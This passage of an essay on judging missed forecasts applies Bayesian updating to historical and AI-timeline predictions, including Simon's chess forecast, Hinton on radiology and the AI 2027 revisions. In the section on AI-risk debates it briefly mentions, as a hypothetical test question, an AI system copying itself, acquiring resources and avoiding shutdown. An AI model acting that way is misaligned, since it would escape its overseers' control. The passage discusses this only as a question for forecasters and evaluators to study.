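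In 2001 Michael Strevens argued that Dorling had mixed two effects together. An observation can show that the theory and the assumption are not both true, and it can also favor or count against the theory in some other way. Strevens isolated the first effect. If the theory and the assumption are independent, and if together they guaranteed the event, then:

new confidence = old confidence × (1 − a) / (1 − old confidence × a)

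Here a is the forecaster's confidence in the assumption before the miss. Someone who was 80% sure of a theory and 75% sure of the assumption should fall to 50% on the theory. If they had been 95% sure of the assumption, they should fall to about 17%. A forecaster who treated the background conditions as nearly certain can't later blame them for the miss and keep most of their confidence in the theory.

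Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied in 2005 that Strevens's simplification is a much stronger assumption than it looks, because real observations rarely just rule out the combination of a theory and its supporting assumptions. That seems right for forecasting, where few theories guarantee anything by a given date. The direction of Strevens's result is still useful. Forecasters can also avoid part of the objection to Dorling by writing down their probabilities before the outcome, so that they can't choose them afterward to save the theory, though the probabilities may still be poor.

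Side assumptions also weaken a prediction before it is tested. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which reports on an experiment comparing theories of consciousness, notes that some theories yield a prediction only with extra assumptions, and that their supporters may then have little confidence in it. Whether such a prediction fails or succeeds, the result should change belief in the theory less.

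### When a defense is warranted

The Oslo analyst can now defend herself properly. She says the road authority slowed down its work on permits, which had nothing to do with the technology. Suppose that before the deadline she gave this a 25% chance, whether or not her theory was right, and that these were her chances for the rides:

| | Theory right | Theory wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Authority works at its usual speed | 95% | 36% |
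| Authority slows down | 35% | 12% |

These numbers average out to the same 80% and 30% as before, so the miss still takes her confidence to 0.53. It also raises the probability of a slowdown by the authority from 25% to 58%. Her excuse is now more likely true than false, but it doesn't justify confidence above 0.53, because her original forecast already allowed for a slowdown. If she cites the possible slowdown again as a reason to stay at 0.80, she is counting it twice.

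She needs evidence other than the miss itself. If the authority's records show that it did slow down, her confidence should go back up to about 0.75. If they show that it worked at its usual speed, her confidence should fall to about 0.24, far below where the miss alone had left it. A forecaster who offers an excuse is therefore taking a risk only when the excuse can be checked.

In general, a defense of a missed forecast is justified to the extent that independent evidence supports it, it would also excuse a rival who made the same wrong forecast, and it leads to a new prediction that can fail.

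The condition about rivals follows from the likelihood ratio. If a slow authority explains why one company's taxis didn't arrive, it also explains why another's didn't, and an analyst who accepts the explanation only for her own side is applying two different ratios to the same evidence. Tetlock's experts often did this. Collins says they commonly described their own misses as near misses, but almost none of them asked for the same allowance for other people who had predicted something that didn't happen. Their own misses may still have been close, and an analyst who accepts an excuse from everybody may still be accepting a bad one.

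The new prediction can be about the past or the future. Someone who says that the Soviet coup nearly succeeded can predict what the archives will show about the loyalty of particular army units. The analyst can predict that the rides will start within a year of the authority clearing its backlog. An explanation that would fit any result has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it can't restore the confidence lost after the miss.

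Independent evidence deserves the most weight of the three conditions. If the records clearly show that the authority stopped work for a year, the analyst has a good defense, even if she would not have accepted it from a competitor. The other two are most useful when the evidence is limited, as it often is in disputes about AI.

### AI experts who stated their updates in advance

People who disagree about AI have already tried something close to reputational bets. In *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025), including Tetlock, brought together AI experts and skilled forecasters with opposing views on whether AI could destroy humanity this century. They asked the participants to exchange their best arguments and then look together for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the longer-term risk.

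An earlier account of the project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, covers 22 participants. The "concerned" group, all experts in the field, gave a 20% chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The "skeptical" group, mostly superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments), gave a 0.12% chance. Neither group moved substantially toward the other.

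One of the strongest cruxes was whether evaluators would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants estimated that learning the answer to such a question would, on average, narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between the groups by only about 1 point.

Bayes' rule allows a gap like this to last even if neither side is closed-minded. A skeptic at 0.12% would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200 to reach 20%. Suppose an event occurs that both groups agree is 3.5 times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it is not. This evidence, as strong as the analyst's miss, would move the skeptics from 0.12% to about 0.4% and the concerned group from 20% to about 47%. Both groups would have responded correctly, but they would be further apart in percentage points than before.

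A larger tournament had a similar result. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side materially changed the other's views. The researchers suspect that people look for confirming evidence when they don't expect anyone to score their forecasts soon. That may well be part of the explanation, but even a perfect Bayesian wouldn't change their views much after hearing mostly familiar arguments.

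Scholars in other fields who have worked with their opponents report more change in their beliefs. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed such scholars and found that about 34% described some change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. The 34% may be too high because the scholars were judging their own open-mindedness. They had also usually run a study together and seen its results, while the people arguing about AI had mainly seen each other's arguments.

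None of the participants in the AI study was responding to a failed prediction, because the cruxes had not yet resolved. The study therefore measured how far arguments persuaded them, and it can't show how defensive they will be after a miss. It did record how much they said particular results would change their beliefs. A skeptic who said in advance that a result would barely matter, and whose belief barely changes when it happens, will have updated as promised.

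## The claim that only the timing was wrong

A forecaster who says that only the timing was wrong admits that the date was mistaken but still expects the event, and considers the reasons for expecting it as good as before. This protects the theory well, because the date was the part that anyone could check. Once the forecaster names a later date, critics have to wait for that one to pass too.

The defense works only while the predicted event can still happen. Tetlock's specialists favored it for Quebec, where the separatists could hold another referendum, but seldom used it for South Africa once Mandela was president. Nearly all AI milestones could still happen, so an AI forecaster can say "not yet" for decades and nobody can prove the claim false.

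How much a miss should damage the theory depends on how much the forecaster had staked on the date.

### What a missed date costs

In an invented example, a fast theory and a slow theory about an AI milestone start out equally credible, at 0.50 each. Under the fast theory, the milestone has a 90% chance of arriving by a certain date and a 10% chance of not arriving. Under the slow theory, the chances are 20% and 80%. If the date passes without the milestone, confidence in the fast theory should fall to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.80), or about 0.11.

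If the fast theory had implied only a 50% chance by that date, the same miss would lower the theory's probability to 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.80), or about 0.38.

| Chance by the date if the fast theory is right | Confidence after a miss | Confidence after a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| 30% | 0.47 | 0.60 |

Hedging reduces both the penalty for a missed forecast and the reward for a correct one. A forecaster who said 90% beforehand and explains after a miss that timing is always uncertain is asking to be judged as leniently as someone who said 50%.

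Small drops in a theory's probability also add up. If the fast theory implies a 50% chance of the event in each new period and the slow one 20%, the probability of the fast theory falls from 0.5 to 0.38 after one miss, 0.28 after two and 0.20 after three. No single miss looks decisive, and a forecaster who treats each new date as a fresh start will never notice the total decline.

Moving the date is still sometimes correct. The forecaster from the first section gave a milestone a 20% chance of arriving in 2027 and a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. If it doesn't arrive in 2027, she has to spread that 20% over the remaining years in proportion, and her chance for the end of 2030 drops to 37.5%. Her median moves past 2030 although she has learned only that the milestone didn't arrive in 2027.

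### Dates that recede with the calendar

Some events are no closer after a long wait than at the start. A radioactive atom with a 20% chance of decaying this year has the same 20% chance next year, if it hasn't decayed by then. Statisticians call this a constant hazard, where the hazard is the chance that something happens in the next period given that it hasn't happened yet. At 20% a year, the average wait is 1 / 0.20, or 5 years, and after a year without decay the average remaining wait is still 5 years.

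Someone who thinks an AI breakthrough works like this can say "about five years away" in 2026 and again in 2036 without contradiction. But ten years without a breakthrough would still be evidence against the belief. The probability of ten such years in a row is 11% if the chance of a breakthrough is 20% a year, and 82% if it is 2% a year. A person who initially thought the two rates equally likely should then give the higher one a probability of about 0.12.

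Her expected wait, averaged over the two rates, should also have grown, from 27.5 years at the start to about 45 after ten years without the event. If a forecaster is unsure of the rate and sees no sign of progress, the expected date should move later by more than a year each year.

A constant hazard, meaning the same chance of arrival each year, suits events that depend on a lucky discovery. Most AI forecasts instead rest on theories in which computing power, data and better methods accumulate, so each year brings the milestone closer and the remaining wait should shrink. If AI advances at a fraction r of the pace a forecaster assumed, and she keeps assuming the original pace, her predicted date slips by 1 − r years every year. At 65% of the assumed pace, that is about four months a year. If her date slips a full year every year, then by her own measure AI has made no progress toward the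 milestone.

A forecaster with a theory of steady progress can't excuse a missed date by saying the timing was unpredictable, as a physicist can with the decay of a single atom. She can correct her estimate of the pace, and if the new estimate is right, she should need to do so only once.

### Forty years for chess

In a talk in November 1957, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it from competing. He and his colleague Allen Newell published the talk the next year. In May 1997, nearly 40 years after the talk, IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov 3.5 to 2.5 in a six-game match.

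So the event did happen, but it took about four times as long as forecast. That doesn't mean anyone should have accepted the timing defense at the deadline in 1967, when there was much less evidence for it than there would be by 1988. In 1967 the best-known program, MIT's Mac Hack, had just begun to enter human tournaments and played like a modest club player. Nothing about it suggested a champion within a few years. By 1983 a program called Belle had reached master strength, and in 1988 Deep Thought, a forerunner of Deep Blue, beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament game. Anyone who said in 1988 that only the timing had been wrong could cite a series of weaker results that had arrived late but in the expected order.

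The forecast also combined the claim that computers could beat the best human players at all with the claim that Simon and Newell understood the problem well enough to expect this within ten years. The miss was weak evidence against the first claim but counted heavily against the second. Forecasters who say that only the timing was wrong often defend the first claim in place of the second, and "it will happen someday" is a far safer belief than their original forecast.

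A predicted event can happen late for reasons the forecaster didn't have in mind, so Deep Blue's eventual success only partly supports Simon and Newell's original reasoning. They were interested in programs that solved problems as people do, using heuristics, or rules of thumb, to pick out a few promising options. Deep Blue used a great deal of human chess knowledge, but it won largely by examining around 200 million positions a second on special chips.

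### Hinton and the radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, because it would be trained on far more images than any doctor could see. He added that it might be ten years.

Demand for radiologists did not collapse. When the New York Times returned to the forecast in May 2025, the Mayo Clinic employed more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Hinton replied by email that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He also said that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. This is a different defense from asking for more time, because it changes what the forecast was about.

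On image analysis, his timing defense had some support. He had originally mentioned ten years, so he wasn't inventing the extra time afterward. The field also showed signs of moving in the direction he described. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, about three quarters of them for radiology. Clearance doesn't show that a device outperforms a radiologist, but one would expect products like these to appear before any that do.

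The claim that only the timing was wrong is a much weaker defense of his advice to stop training radiologists. Training a radiologist in the United States takes about five years after medical school. Someone who started in 2016 finished around 2021 and found plenty of work. The advice depended almost entirely on timing, so it was wrong whatever happens to radiology later.

### Musk's renewed dates

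In March 2024 Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote on X that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, and smarter than all humans combined by 2029. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026 he said that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of 2026, and no later than 2027. He moved his date for AI surpassing all humans combined to 2030 or 2031.

A forecaster who renews a prediction this way relies on the timing defense, even without stating it. The two statements were 22 months apart, and the predicted date for an AI smarter than any human moved back by 12 to 24 months, or close to a year for each year that passed.

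His longer record looks somewhat better. In July 2020 he told the New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. Over the five and a half years from then to January 2026, his predicted date moved later by about one and a half to two and a half years. The two dates are only roughly comparable, though, because "vastly smarter than humans" is a stronger claim than "smarter than any human".

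If Musk's "probably" meant about 70%, and a skeptic had said 20%, someone undecided between them should lower their probability that Musk's view is right from 0.50 to about 0.27 after the miss at the end of 2025. That is a real drop, but it leaves a fair chance that he is right about the pace and was a little early. The main difficulty is that he gave observers little to measure in the meantime, because he didn't define "smarter" or name any lesser results that should have come first.

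There is also some evidence that the heads of AI companies are usually early by a modest amount. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, AI researchers and the general public had all expected too little. Only the company leaders had mostly been too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. This makes "right, but early" a believable account of their forecasts as a group. But progress was unusually fast in that period, and a pattern in such short forecasts may not hold for a claim about surpassing every human being.

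### What *AI 2027* forecast

The AI 2027 case is the best documented of the four, though strictly speaking it isn't yet a miss. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes AI systems taking over coding early in 2027 and becoming superintelligent, meaning much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, within about a year. As of early December 2026, neither date has arrived. The forecasters began moving their dates long before any deadline and left a dated record each time.

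By the day *AI 2027* was published, Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028. The launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, carried the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". In it the blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario, explained that they had kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year and changing it would be annoying. Lifland later told AXRP that shifting the scenario to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a large amount of work. Alexander suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", or one with roughly a one in five chance of things going at least that fast.

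A supplement, *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders AI 2027*, gave widely varying dates for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* reports who gave which dates. Lifland's median was 2030, with an 80% range from 2026 to beyond 2050. His collaborator Nikola Jurkovic gave 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2040. Three professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch had a combined median of 2033. Their date was later partly because a team of AI agents would still have to choose an approach, divide up the work and fit the results together.

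A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* found the title very odd given those numbers, because by the authors' own beliefs, events would falsify the warning just before anyone needed it. The reply was that every author considered roughly 2027 the most likely year and gave it at least a 20% chance. Both points seem fair. The authors published the spread from the start, so they are entitled to cite it if 2027 turns out to be too early. But far more people saw the title than the supplement, and the authors got attention from the specific date while the wide spread protected them if that date proved wrong.

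### How the dates moved

The AI Futures Project forecasts dates for several milestones, and these dates can be compared only when they refer to the same milestone. An Automated Coder is an AI that a leading company would choose to keep over its human software engineers. A Superhuman AI Researcher is a more capable AI that the company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The group defines AGI as Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which matches top human experts at nearly everything.

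| Milestone | Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| TED-AI (AGI) | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| TED-AI (AGI) | January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| TED-AI (AGI) | April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
| Automated Coder | January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| Automated Coder | April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| Automated Coder | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
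| Superhuman AI Researcher | November 2026 | during 2027 | during 2027 |

Every revision the authors made in the rest of 2025, after the scenario came out, moved the dates later. AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) shows that in May, a month after publication, updated versions of Lifland's two models put superhuman coding two years later than before. By November Kokotajlo was telling people "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that the group's new model, released in December, put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one. Much of the difference came from expecting AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding itself.

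Between January 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved from 2027 to the end of 2030, a delay of more than three years. Anyone who knew his forecasts only up to that point would have had good reason to distrust his next date.

Some newspapers that covered the change in January 2026 confused the milestones as well as the statistics. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom" because AI would take longer to code autonomously. But these are separate events in the scenario, where AI automates coding in 2027 and, in only one of the two endings, kills nearly everyone in 2030. A headline in the magazine Inc. said that he had predicted the end of humanity in 2027, which doesn't happen even in the darker ending.

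TechCentral.ie reported that Kokotajlo and colleagues now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s instead of 2027. At the time, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was late 2029, while Lifland's was in the early 2030s. According to the AI Futures Project, several newspapers had attributed the default date on its website to Kokotajlo, although that date came from Lifland's settings. The group has since changed the default, which suggests that it accepted part of the blame.

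### Grading a scenario before its date

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that progress on the measurable predictions was roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and found that most of the descriptive predictions were on pace.

The results varied. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario predicted that AI would score 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. The leading company's value reached $500 billion in October instead of June. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete grew at 66% of the pace shown on a graph the group had published in 2025, but that graph contained an error, and growth was 104% of the pace on a corrected version.

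The 65% figure depends partly on judgment. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75%, but the group averaged over categories because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which it considered less informative. Its choice of the method that made its record look worse suggests that it wasn't only protecting that record.

At 65% of the predicted pace, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Others can check this version of the timing defense because the forecasters measured the delay and used it to calculate the new dates.

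The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected things remote from what AI can really do, such as benchmark scores and data center construction. By the group's own estimate, uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up research, had progressed only 17% as much as the scenario predicted. The objection is serious because the whole scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research. A member of the group answered that revenue had since overtaken the scenario's prediction. Revenue is relevant to how useful AI is, but it doesn't directly measure uplift.

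### Back to 2027

The dates then began to move earlier. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for an Automated Coder more than a year earlier, under the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" The update relied mainly on the time horizons measured by METR, a research organization that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. Lifland and Kokotajlo had thought the time horizon was doubling every five and a half months, and now estimated that it was doubling every four to four and a half.

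Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This reason is looser, since a forecaster who can lower the requirement after being impressed could also raise it after being disappointed, and so justify nearly any date.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* raised the estimated pace to 70–90% of the scenario's. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was now November 2027, with an 80% range of January 2027 to April 2030. Lifland's range was June 2027 to October 2070.

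METR then estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would be five months ahead of the scenario. They subtitled their November post "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". All of them now thought that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. Their probabilities for TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

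The subtitle makes this sound like a return to the original forecast, but the group also said that its model had been wrong and began listing possible reasons. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance to a speedup that large by November. The December 2025 model had moved the dates later largely because the group expected less speedup from AI before full automation, and that expectation turned out to be too cautious. The 2025 scenario seems to have been more accurate on that point than the revision that replaced it.

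Other writers thought the group had now moved too far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also complained that many people were only now making changes they should have made months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their internal pace. If he is right, the forecasters had been slow to respond to evidence for shorter timelines, whereas critics of AI forecasts usually suspect the reverse.

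Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepted much of METR's evidence on how far AI was speeding up AI research, but thought it bore on only one of the milestones. People who expect a long wait mostly doubt the next step, from a Superhuman AI Researcher to an AI that beats experts in every field (TED-AI), because that step may require data that AI can only collect slowly in the outside world. Someone with that view could see a Superhuman AI Researcher arrive in 2027 and still have little reason to expect TED-AI soon after.

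If the AI researcher exists by the end of 2027 but TED-AI doesn't, the group could reasonably say that TED-AI is just late, and Tadepalli could reasonably say that he predicted the gap. To judge the group, people would have to look at what was holding TED-AI back.

A miss in 2027 would also hurt the group's credibility more now than it would have before. In April 2025 the group gave 2027 about a 20% chance. If a reader were undecided between the group and a skeptic who said 5%, a miss would lower the reader's confidence in the group's view from 0.50 to only about 0.46. If the group's probability for a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is now 60%, a miss would lower that confidence to about 0.30, against the same skeptic.

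### When to believe that an event is merely late

The defense is strongest when forecasters published a range of dates before they needed it. Hinton's "might be ten years" is a small example. The range has to be narrow enough to rule something out. A forecaster who gives an 80% range from 2027 to 2070 can call almost any outcome late, but can't claim much credit if the event comes early.

Intermediate results are better evidence than a spread, because they show whether there has been any progress. A theory of steady progress implies that certain easier milestones come first. If they arrive late but in order, the theory may have the right mechanism and the wrong speed. If they don't arrive, or if the final milestone stays just as far off when they do, the mechanism is in doubt. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave Anthropic some credit for making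 a forecast at all and put the chance of it coming true at about 6%, but wished the company had also said what should happen before then.

The intermediate results should be close to what drives the theory. Company revenue is easy to look up, but it could grow for years without AI speeding up AI research. For the AI 2027 scenario, that speedup, called uplift, is the better marker, even though it is hard to measure and researchers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

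Revisions in both directions also help, because they show that a forecaster responds to evidence as well as to deadlines. How many go each way matters less than the reasons for them, since even a perfectly rational forecaster will push the predicted date back many times by small amounts during quiet periods and bring it forward a few times by large amounts after breakthroughs. Kokotajlo's three-year slip in 2025 looks better in hindsight because he reversed much of it within months when the measurements changed.

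The strongest evidence against the defense is a predicted date that moves back a year every year while the forecaster still claims steady progress. Forecasters can guard against this by saying in advance how many missed dates they would accept. In the invented case, where the event has a 50% chance in each period under the fast theory and 20% under the slow one, the fifth miss in a row lowers the probability of the fast theory below 0.10. Anyone who has put numbers on both theories can work out roughly when to stop waiting before the first date passes, which answers the complaint by Lakatos's critics that nobody could say when that should be.

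## The claim that it almost happened

After the Soviet Union broke up, a specialist who had predicted firmer Communist control could no longer say that it was merely late, but could still say that it had nearly happened. Forecasters who use this defense admit that the event did not occur, then describe a small change that would have produced it. If the change really was small, they look unlucky instead of mistaken.

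In the Soviet case, the small change is easy to imagine. The plotters of August 1991 detained Gorbachev in Crimea but failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, who rallied opposition to them in Moscow. Even if they had arrested him on the first morning, the specialists' forecast would have come true only if the army had crushed the protests, the republics that wanted independence had given in, and the new rulers had lasted until 1993. If each of these steps had a 60% chance, given the ones before it, the forecast had only about a 22% chance of coming true.

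The plotters were also trying to win back control that the Party was already losing. The Party had given up its constitutional monopoly on power in March 1990. Specialists who predicted in 1988 that it would tighten its grip had not expected it to need a coup, so even a successful coup would have made them only partly right.

Specialists who had expected white minority rule to continue in South Africa tended to say that it could easily have done so without two exceptional leaders, F. W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela. De Klerk became president in 1989 after his predecessor, P. W. Botha, had a stroke, and he released Mandela from prison in February 1990. A healthier Botha might well have resisted change for longer. But Botha had met Mandela in July 1989, and sanctions would have hurt the economy under any president.

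The South African claim is that history could have gone differently, which is weaker than saying it nearly did. Tetlock credits the term "close-call counterfactual" to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In a 1990 paper, Kahneman and Carol Varey argued that people say something "almost" happened when they have seen events heading toward it. The coup fits this better than Botha's stroke does.

### Accepting only the helpful what-ifs

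In Tetlock's 1998 study of historical turning points, believers in neorealist balancing tended to reject the idea that the Soviet Union would have collapsed in the Second World War if the German army had better exploited local hatred of Stalin's regime. Yet mistaken forecasters readily agreed that a few plotters' blunders had decided the Soviet Union's fate in 1991.

Someone could reasonably treat the two cases differently, because a war between huge armies may depend less on single decisions than a three-day coup does. But the judgments favored the expert's own side so regularly that they look suspicious.

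Tetlock's remedy is what the economist Albert Hirschman called "self-subversion", a willingness to accept what-ifs that hurt one's own view. A self-subverting liberal might grant that the Soviet Union could still exist if Ronald Reagan had never been president, and a conservative might grant that it could have collapsed without him. Tetlock says that superforecasters find this easier than most people do. Most people become more convinced that they were meant to be with their partner when reminded of the accidents that brought them together, while superforecasters accept that they could easily have married someone else.

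Imagining how events could have gone differently is also a fair way to check a forecaster's motive. Specialists who think the coup nearly saved the Party should also be able to name small changes that would have brought the Party down sooner. If they can think only of accidents that would have saved it, they are probably protecting their forecast.

### How imagining an alternative makes it more believable

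Even a forecaster with no reputation to protect can overestimate how close an event came to happening, because describing it in detail makes it seem more likely. In Tetlock and Lebow's 2001 experiments on the Cuban missile crisis, experts thought violence had remained possible until later in the crisis after they divided up the possible violent endings themselves. The same happened when the researchers gave them events that could have led to war.

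Some of that shift may have been an improvement. People who know how a crisis ended tend to see the ending as inevitable, and thinking about alternatives counteracts this. Nobody knows the true chance of war on any given day in October 1962, so the experiments can't show which group of experts was closer to it.

Adding up an expert's probabilities can show when her answers are inconsistent. In an invented example, an expert gives violence a 20% chance and peace 80%. When asked separately about four kinds of violent ending, she gives each a 10% chance. Those add up to 40%, which together with the 80% for peace makes 120%, so at least one of her numbers must be too high.

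Detail can mislead people even when they consider a single story. In 1982 Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group judged how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another judged how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that Washington and Moscow would then break off relations. The second group gave a higher probability, although a break that follows an invasion can't be more likely than a break for any reason.

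A close-call defense needs a detailed story of how the predicted event could have happened. In a story where the 1991 Soviet coup succeeds, each added detail, such as Yeltsin in custody or a tank division loyal to the plotters outside parliament, makes the story easier to picture but less probable. A specialist who has retold it for years may sincerely believe it. One safeguard is to assign a probability to every way the crisis could have ended, including the uneventful ones, and check that the probabilities add up to 100%.

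### Measuring a near miss in Quebec

The forecasters who expected Quebec to leave Canada had vote counts, not just a story, to support the claim that it almost happened. According to Élections Québec's *1995 referendum on Québec's accession to sovereignty*, 2,362,648 people voted No and 2,308,360 voted Yes, so No won with 50.58% and a lead of 54,288 votes. Tetlock's 1998 paper gives the No vote as 50.1%, which would make the margin about a sixth of its actual size. Still, by the official count, Yes would have won if 27,145 No voters had switched, or about 1 in 172 of those who cast a valid ballot.

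The official count can also rule out plausible what-ifs, such as the claim a disappointed forecaster might make that rejected ballots decided the referendum. Officials rejected 86,501 ballots, more than the winning margin, but about 81% of them would have had to be Yes votes to change the result. The chief electoral officer investigated unusually high rejection rates in three districts, but all three had voted heavily for No, so counting the rejected ballots there would probably have widened No's lead.

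A narrow result should change beliefs less than a wide one. Suppose one school of experts expected a Yes vote of about 55%, a rival school expected about 45%, and each expected to be within three points about two thirds of the time (a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3). Someone undecided between them who learns only that No won should lower their confidence in the first school from 0.50 to about 0.05. If they learn that the Yes vote was 49.42%, they should lower it only to about 0.34, because the rival school was also several points off.

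By the same calculation, if the Yes vote had been 50.58%, confidence in the first school should have risen to about 0.66, whereas news of a Yes victory without the margin would have raised it to 0.95. Forecasters who argue that a narrow loss should count less against their view must therefore accept that a narrow win counts less in its favor.

The first school can claim this allowance because officials counted the votes, both sides had accepted the count as the test before the vote, and the formula treats the two schools alike. The scale must also reflect what caused the outcome. A lottery player whose number is one digit off was no closer to winning than anyone else, because the draw is random, but a vote share of 49% does show that nearly half the voters wanted sovereignty.

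Even so, a Yes vote came closer to happening than separation did. The ballot question asked whether Quebec should become sovereign after formally offering Canada a new economic and political partnership. A Yes vote would have been followed by that offer, and nobody knows how Canada would have responded. An expert who had predicted a Yes vote was nearly right, but one who had predicted an independent Quebec needs further evidence about what would have come next to claim the same.

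### One point short of gold

The International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest in which school students attempt six problems worth seven points each, provides a comparable scale for AI. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 points out of 42, and gold medals started at 29. Axios' *Google DeepMind AI becoming a math whiz* (2024) described the result as one point short of gold, while Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) presented it as a success. Anyone who had predicted an AI gold medal for 2024 could reasonably have said that it almost happened, though the company itself was not defending a missed forecast.

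Two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, marked the solutions by the contest's own rules, and the points system existed long before the AI systems did. But the gold threshold varies by year. IMO's *Results* gives it as 32 points in 2023, 29 in 2024 and 35 in 2025, so the same 28 points would have been four short in 2023 and seven short in 2025. *imo medal boundaries* compares various rules for choosing the cut-offs. Because the cut-offs depend on how the year's contestants performed, a forecaster could know in advance how judges would award points but not how many points gold would require.

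The systems were also further from gold than the one-point gap makes it seem. They earned full marks on four problems and nothing on the two in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. A student can earn a point for partial progress, but AlphaProof searched for complete proofs in Lean, a formal language for writing proofs that a computer can check. To reach gold, it would probably have had to solve another whole problem, which would have raised the score to 35.

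How close a forecast came also depends on its wording. People translated the problems into formal language by hand, and the systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others. Students had two sessions of four and a half hours each. A forecast of "a gold medal under contest conditions" therefore missed by much more than a forecast of "a gold-medal score", which missed narrowly.

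A year later an AI system met those conditions. Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that a Google DeepMind model had solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points. It worked in ordinary language and within the students' time limit, and the contest's coordinators marked its answers. OpenAI's model also scored 35.

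The cut-off for gold that year was 35, so both models scored the minimum they needed. A skeptic who had predicted that no AI would win gold in 2025 could have claimed to be almost right, by a margin similar to the optimist's in 2024 and on the same scale. Anyone who accepted the optimist's excuse should have taken the skeptic's seriously too.

Later contests help show how much each near miss meant. Suppose one observer took the 28 points as a sign that gold was close and gave it an 80% chance in 2025, while another thought the score meant little and gave it 30%. After the gold, someone who had thought the two views equally likely should give the first a probability of about 73%. The skeptic's excuse fared worse, since a model from the Chinese company RedNote had earned full marks by July 2026 (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*).

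The 2025 result is weaker evidence about AlphaProof itself, because Google DeepMind reached gold with a different kind of system. The near miss in 2024 was a good sign that some AI would soon reach gold, but it was less useful for predicting which method would succeed.

### Why "almost human-level" is hard to check

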